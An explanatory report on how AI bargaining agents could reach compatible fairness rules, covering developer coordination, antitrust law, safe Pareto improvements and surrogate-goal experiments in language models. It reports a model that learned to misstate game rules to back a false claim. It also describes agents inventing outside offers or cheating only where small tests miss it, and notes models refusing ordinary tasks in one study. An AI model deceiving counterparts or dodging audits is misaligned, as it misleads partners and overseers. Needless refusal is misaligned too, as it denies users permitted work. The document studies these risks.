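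*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) is more pessimistic. It describes deliberation between language-model agents with different ethical frameworks, and argues from Arrow's theorem that such agents can't be expected to reach a universally fair consensus, however well developers train them. The theorem says that no voting rule can combine individual rankings of three or more options while meeting a few reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to the bargainers here, because welfare functions use the size of each payoff, not just its rank. The incentive to insist on one's preferred fairness rule is a more direct obstacle, since a company gains nothing from an agent that loses the debate.

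Agents can avoid the debate if the group already recognizes an authority. In *Normative Modules* (2024), language-model agents joined a group of programmed agents and had to work out which of several institutions the group treated as authoritative. Agents with a module for this task identified the institution faster and matched the group's behavior better. Two companies' bargainers meeting for the first time have no such group to observe.

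### A floor under disagreement

Agents could also keep their different rules and agree only to make failure less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate after a conflict. Each program has a default action and a function that maps a bad outcome to one better for both players. If the functions return the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

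The functions still have to match, which could bring back the original disagreement. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* constructs strategies that don't require agents to coordinate on one bargaining solution. It claims that self-interested agents with complete information will avoid any outcome that is worse for everyone than every efficient outcome.

On the 3/5/7 pie, every efficient split gives each player at least 3. Two agents that demand 5 and 7 would then get about 3 each instead of nothing. If players can demand any amount, an efficient split can leave one player with zero, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

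A floor also makes greedy demands less risky. If a stubborn agent still gets 3 when a partner refuses, demanding 7 is worthwhile once more than 50 percent of partners yield, down from the earlier 71 percent.

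## Developers agreeing on one bargaining solution in advance

An agent that accepts several fairness rules gives its partner a reason to insist on one of them. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on one rule before they train their agents. Stefan Torges makes a detailed case for this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*. He is mainly worried about very powerful systems, for which a failed deal could mean war, but his reasoning also applies to two companies splitting 10 units.

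### Why developers and not their agents

The argument has three premises:

1. Highly capable agents can still follow incompatible rules.
2. Agents that try to choose a common rule face another bargaining problem.
3. Present-day developers know less than future agents will about who gains from each rule, so they will find it easier to agree.

Torges supports the first premise with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, yet they came close to it. He argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have failed, because skill at bargaining doesn't determine which of several efficient deals to insist on. Agents can also start from different beliefs, shaped by the random starting state of their networks or by their training partners. One may then make a sincere threat that the other takes for a bluff.

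Torges supports this with evidence about people. In the ultimatum game, Western university students usually offer an average of 42 to 48 percent, while one study of fifteen small-scale societies found averages from 25 to 57 percent. People from different cultures also seem to cooperate less with each other, but he counts this as weak evidence, since distrust of strangers would explain it too. The tit-for-tat agents that earned nothing when their welfare functions differed are more direct evidence, though they were far from superintelligent.

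*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how more capable agents could have the same problem. Its agents can make binding commitments before they bargain, but they may take time to learn of each other's commitments. If both commit to demanding 60 percent during that delay, they deadlock. An agent might also refuse to look at its partner's commitments, to show that the partner can't influence it. A greater ability to make commitments can therefore make deadlock more likely.

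The second premise is easiest to see in the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, where the utilitarian rule gives the players (4, 1) and the egalitarian rule gives them (2, 2). If the players choose a rule first, player 1 wants the utilitarian one and player 2 the egalitarian one, so they face the same conflict with the same payoffs, which Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down."

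Agents might instead reason their way to a common rule by looking for the right axioms and accepting any reasonable result. Torges thinks this is possible but doubts that training will reliably favor such reasoning. Each of the four standard rules also violates at least one axiom that another rule satisfies, so two careful agents could agree on all the proofs but disagree about which axiom to give up. Agents are more likely to reach a common rule this way in symmetric games, where all four rules give an equal split.

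The second premise also applies to developers. Torges models their choice of a rule as a game of Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer visibly commits first, the other does best to follow. But if they choose at the same time, as in a close race, they may choose differently. If they release a series of systems, each may hold out, hoping the other gives in. His case for developers therefore depends on the third premise.

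### How much ignorance is enough

Torges expects developers to be unsure about their own values, which rule they prefer and what each rule would bring them. This uncertainty makes the rules look more alike to them, while the benefit of avoiding conflict stays clear. He adds that people who don't know what the best possible deals are tend to explore options instead of holding out for a favorite, although they may end up with a worse deal than they could have had.

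The game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2) gives a rough test of whether companies would agree on a rule. A company that thinks it is equally likely to be either player expects 2.5 on average under the utilitarian rule and 2 under the egalitarian one, so two such companies would both choose the utilitarian rule. Two companies would disagree only if one of them was more than two-thirds sure that it would be player 2.

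Many companies know which side of a bargain they will be on. A firm that sells one product, for example, will be the seller. A laboratory whose general-purpose model bargains for both buyers and sellers has much less at stake in the split, so the third premise fits it better. But its customers know which side they are on, and they could instruct or fine-tune the model to favor them. Developers will also learn more about their positions as they deploy agents, so the third premise is a reason to agree early.

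### Letting a procedure choose the rule

Economists have designed procedures for bargainers who favor different solutions. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) presents the one applied to the 100-unit example in an earlier section. In that procedure's only equilibrium, both sides name the Nash solution.

The result covers solutions that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* assumes risk sensitivity, which means roughly that a side does no worse when its opponent becomes more afraid of risk. The egalitarian rule isn't scale invariant, so the result doesn't cover a company that insists on it.

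Naeve-Steinweg (1999) later showed that van Damme's procedure isn't always Pareto-optimal and proposed a modified version that reaches the same conclusions. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* also found undesirable properties in van Damme's procedure and in a rival one by Chun. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, let any number of players name any bargaining solution, and his procedure again supports the Nash solution.

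These results give selfish developers a reason to name the Nash rule once they have agreed on the procedure. But other procedures support the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and a company that does better under that solution would want one of those. Developers would then argue over procedures instead of rules, as Torges's second premise predicts.

### Compatible features or one joint system

Developers who reach an agreement could build separate systems with compatible features, or they could build a single system together. Torges doubts that they could agree directly on the rule inside a trained network, because the network may represent it only implicitly. They would have to agree on things that shape it, such as the rewards, the training environment or limits on the policies an agent may learn. If their systems are modular, they could share a bargaining module. He gives four examples of what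 an agreement might cover:

- A welfare function for the systems to maximize together, plus policies for detecting and punishing departures from it.
- A procedure for high-stakes negotiations. The agents might each report their own model of the situation, combine the reports by an agreed method, and apply an agreed solution to the result.
- Common instructions for the people who approve or reject an agent's behavior during training.
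- Common guidelines for high-stakes bargaining, for systems that developers steer with written instructions.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that a developer could put strong norms of impartiality into a model spec (a document describing how its model should behave) and let outsiders audit it. These norms settle symmetric games, but developers would still have to specify a rule for asymmetric ones.

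A joint system removes the problem of incompatible demands because one agent serves both companies. Torges prefers this option overall, since the partners would find it harder to back out and would stop racing each other. But they would still have to decide how much weight the system gives to each company's goals, and merging two teams is expensive. Torges leaves open which option developers would choose. The lower cost of compatible features is a weak reason to expect developers to choose them, and he knows of no case in which organizations merged to solve this kind of coordination problem. They usually adopt standards instead. But he sees strong reasons for a joint system if only a few private developers matter and they understand how much is at stake.

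Developers could also end up with compatible systems without an agreement. They might all buy the same bargaining module because it works best, or regulators might require tests of each new system against existing ones. Torges notes that such a requirement could make later developers adapt to the first, which would give every developer a reason to rush to be first.

### How many companies must join

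Suppose the agreement requires agents to demand 5 on the 3/5/7 pie, and everyone outside the agreement demands 7. Demanding 5 then earns more than demanding 3 only when adopters make up more than 60 percent of an agent's partners. This is the same condition as the 40 percent limit on greedy partners.

The outsiders might instead have settled into a stable mix where three sevenths demand 3 and four sevenths demand 7. Each demand then earns 3 on average, so no outsider gains by switching. Adopters also close deals with the outsiders that demand 3, which lowers the threshold to 30 percent.

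| Adopters among partners | Demanding 5, if all others demand 7 | Demanding 5, if others are in the stable mix | Demanding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 60% | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3 |

The threshold falls further if the outsiders respond to the agreement. A demand of 7 fails with every adopter, so some outsiders who demand 7 would switch to 3 until both demands earned the same again. Demanding 5 would then earn more than demanding 3 or 7 once adopters exceeded about 17 percent.

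Below the threshold, companies lose by joining. If 40 percent of partners are adopters and the rest demand 7, an adopter earns 2 per game, while an agent that demands 3 earns 3. Companies could avoid this loss by agreeing that the rule takes effect only when enough of them have signed. They would need to count meetings between agents rather than signatures, because one company with many agents can matter more than several small ones.

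Agents that recognize fellow signatories don't need a threshold. They can demand 5 from each other and treat outsiders as they would have without the agreement, so even two companies would gain from it. An outsider that posed as a signatory and demanded 7 would get nothing.

### False reports of disagreement payoffs

Torges argues that an agreement on compatible features largely enforces itself, because a company that departs from it hurts itself too. This is true of demands, since an agent that secretly demands 7 earns nothing if all the other agents demand 5. But a bargaining solution also requires information about each side, and a company can gain by falsifying this information.

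Suppose two companies agree to use the Nash solution to split a pie of 10, and both get nothing without a deal. Company A then claims to have another offer worth 2. The solution now maximizes (x − 2)(10 − x), where x is A's share, so A gets 6 instead of 5. The egalitarian rule gives the same result. In general, each unit that a company adds to its claimed disagreement payoff raises its share by half a unit.

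If B also claims 2, the split returns to 5–5, so each company has a reason to exaggerate more than the other. If A claims 6 and B claims 5, no division of the pie covers both claims, so the rule produces no deal. The best reply to a claim of c is a claim of 10 − c, and when the two claims add up to exactly 10, each company gets what it claimed. If no one checks the reports, the companies are therefore playing the demand game again, with claims in place of demands.

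Developers could agree to treat every disagreement payoff as zero. That removes the reason to lie about it, but a company with a real offer of 6 elsewhere would then turn down a share of 5, and the two companies would lose a deal worth 4 more than their alternatives combined. Developers could also ask for proof, such as a written offer from another supplier, though some fallback options aren't documented.

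An agent can learn to lie without its developer intending it. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, a model trained only to maximize its own payoff learned to misstate the rules of the game to support a false claim about what it valued. A company that signs the agreement and then rewards its agent for profit could end up with an agent that invents outside offers.

### Checking a trained agent

Inspecting the reward code isn't enough to show that an agent follows the agreed bargaining solution. LOLA agents with the same code and rewards settled on different splits when only the random seed changed, so a company could break the agreement by accident. A company could also train with the agreed reward and later fine-tune the agent with a different one.

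Testing the finished agent would catch some of this. If an agent makes a forbidden demand in 2 percent of games, 150 random test games have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it. But if it does so only in large deals, or only with partners known to yield, small test games won't reveal it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a network computes, as one way to make commitments verifiable, and lists them among capabilities that AI systems might develop.

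The agreement must also leave room for error, and a cheater can exploit that room. If every agent demands 4.75 so that small mistakes don't cause deadlock, an agent that demands 5.25 still closes every deal and takes half a unit more than it should.

Outside inspectors with access to the training process could check whether a company used the reward it declared. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to embed independent evaluators inside AI companies. They would have access much like an employee's to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. The proposal is about slowing the development of dangerous capabilities, but the same access would let evaluators check the reward.

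### Competition law

Developers who agree on how their agents bargain may also be breaking the law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that in the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide markets, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

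Felstead counts agreements that indirectly constrain pricing decisions as price fixing, though he doesn't discuss bargaining rules. If two rival sellers agreed that their agents would always ask for half the gain from a sale, a buyer could no longer get more than half by making them compete. A court might well see this as price fixing. The agreement would probably be easier to defend if a standards body had published the rule and it applied only when the signatories' agents bargained with each other.

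The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to companies that run a joint research venture under a contract, and to standards bodies when they develop standards. It doesn't cover exchanges of cost and price information that a venture doesn't reasonably need. Checking disagreement payoffs requires similar information, since a rival's fallback offer can reveal its prices. An independent auditor could check the offers without passing them on. Felstead suggests that an auditor might strengthen the legal case for a different kind of agreement, in which laboratories pause development when a model fails a safety test.

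Companies have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A company can still ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific plan.

The debate in 2026 has been about coordinating to slow AI development. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the laboratories didn't need a waiver to discuss safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division also considered existing law sufficient and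 offered to meet laboratories that had concerns. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such cooperation needed special protection. A shared bargaining rule would be harder to justify than a safety conversation because it directly affects how money is divided.

### Improving failure without a shared rule

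Some researchers have looked for ways to make bargaining failures less harmful, so that agents don't need a common idea of fairness. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives an example in which two nations divide a territory worth 100. If they can't agree, they fight a war that costs each of them 50. Before bargaining, each nation offers to replace the war with a less harmful outcome if the other makes a matching offer. Both then make the demands they would have made anyway. If those demands are incompatible, both nations end up better off than they would have been after a war. Otherwise, the outcome is the same as it would have been without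 the offers.

Under the post's assumptions, each side ends up at least as well off as if it had given the other everything it wanted. When players can demand any amount of a pie, giving in leaves them with nothing, so that guarantee is zero. Safe Pareto improvements help when failing to agree is worse than giving in, as in a war or a ruinous lawsuit, but not when two companies' agents simply fail to close a deal.

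In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk explains why it prefers this approach to a shared bargaining solution. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split. They also keep their original demands, so the change makes them neither easier to exploit nor more likely to clash. The agenda names three problems that could still keep agents from adopting such a change:

- A partner that accepts the improvement may demand more, because failure now costs it less.
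- A partner that rejects it may demand more from agents that accept it.
- The agents may insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem.

One answer to the first problem is for an agent to make the same demands whether or not its partner takes part. This may not be enough, because an agent could demand 60 percent from everyone when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that its partner wouldn't take part. The agenda leaves open whether an agent must also avoid this kind of increase. The existing proof that selfish agents would choose compatible improvements assumes that they commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to other programs. Such verification isn't currently possible with separately trained neural networks.

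The Center also worries that developers will rule out these methods by accident. For example, a seemingly prudent rule against an AI system ever changing its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available to ask.

### Surrogate goals in language models

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement designed for threats. Suppose Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can make his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance that the agent gives in. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

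Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $300 and his agent refuses 60 percent of such threats. Refusals then cost him an average of $180 per threat without the surrogate goal and nothing with it, while his losses from giving in stay the same. But Alice has no reason to prefer one kind of threat over the other, so Bob may need to make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

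In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. Each had an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a threat to do something pointless, such as spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the money-burning threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

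They tried a prompt that explained the goal, fine-tuning on example answers, and a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat and, if so, rewrites it as an ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten message in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. In a fourth version, they fine-tuned the model for the rewriting step.

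The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which someone's money might burn but nobody was making a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these scenarios and not, for example, campaign against an artist who burns banknotes. The table shows the approximate change in how often the models acted to save the money.

| Method | How closely responses to the two threats matched | Change in scenarios without threats |
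|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Poorly | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Poorly | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. It also had little or no effect on scores on standard ability tests, while the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of them, apparently because the model refused more questions. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

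The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that current models still mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation. The scenarios also used fixed messages instead of an agent that chose its own threats, so they don't test whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to burning money. The three-step method relies on code outside the model, which a developer could remove after an inspection.

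### Adoption so far

No AI laboratory has publicly adopted a shared bargaining rule, and none is known to have given its deployed agents a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk is preparing a pitch to technical staff at AI companies. For now, it plans to ask them only for low-effort steps that keep safe Pareto improvements possible.

The laboratories cooperate on other safety work. Felstead describes a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models. The companies could extend this to bargaining by having their agents divide a pie with each other, similar to the tournaments between laboratories that Torges recommends.
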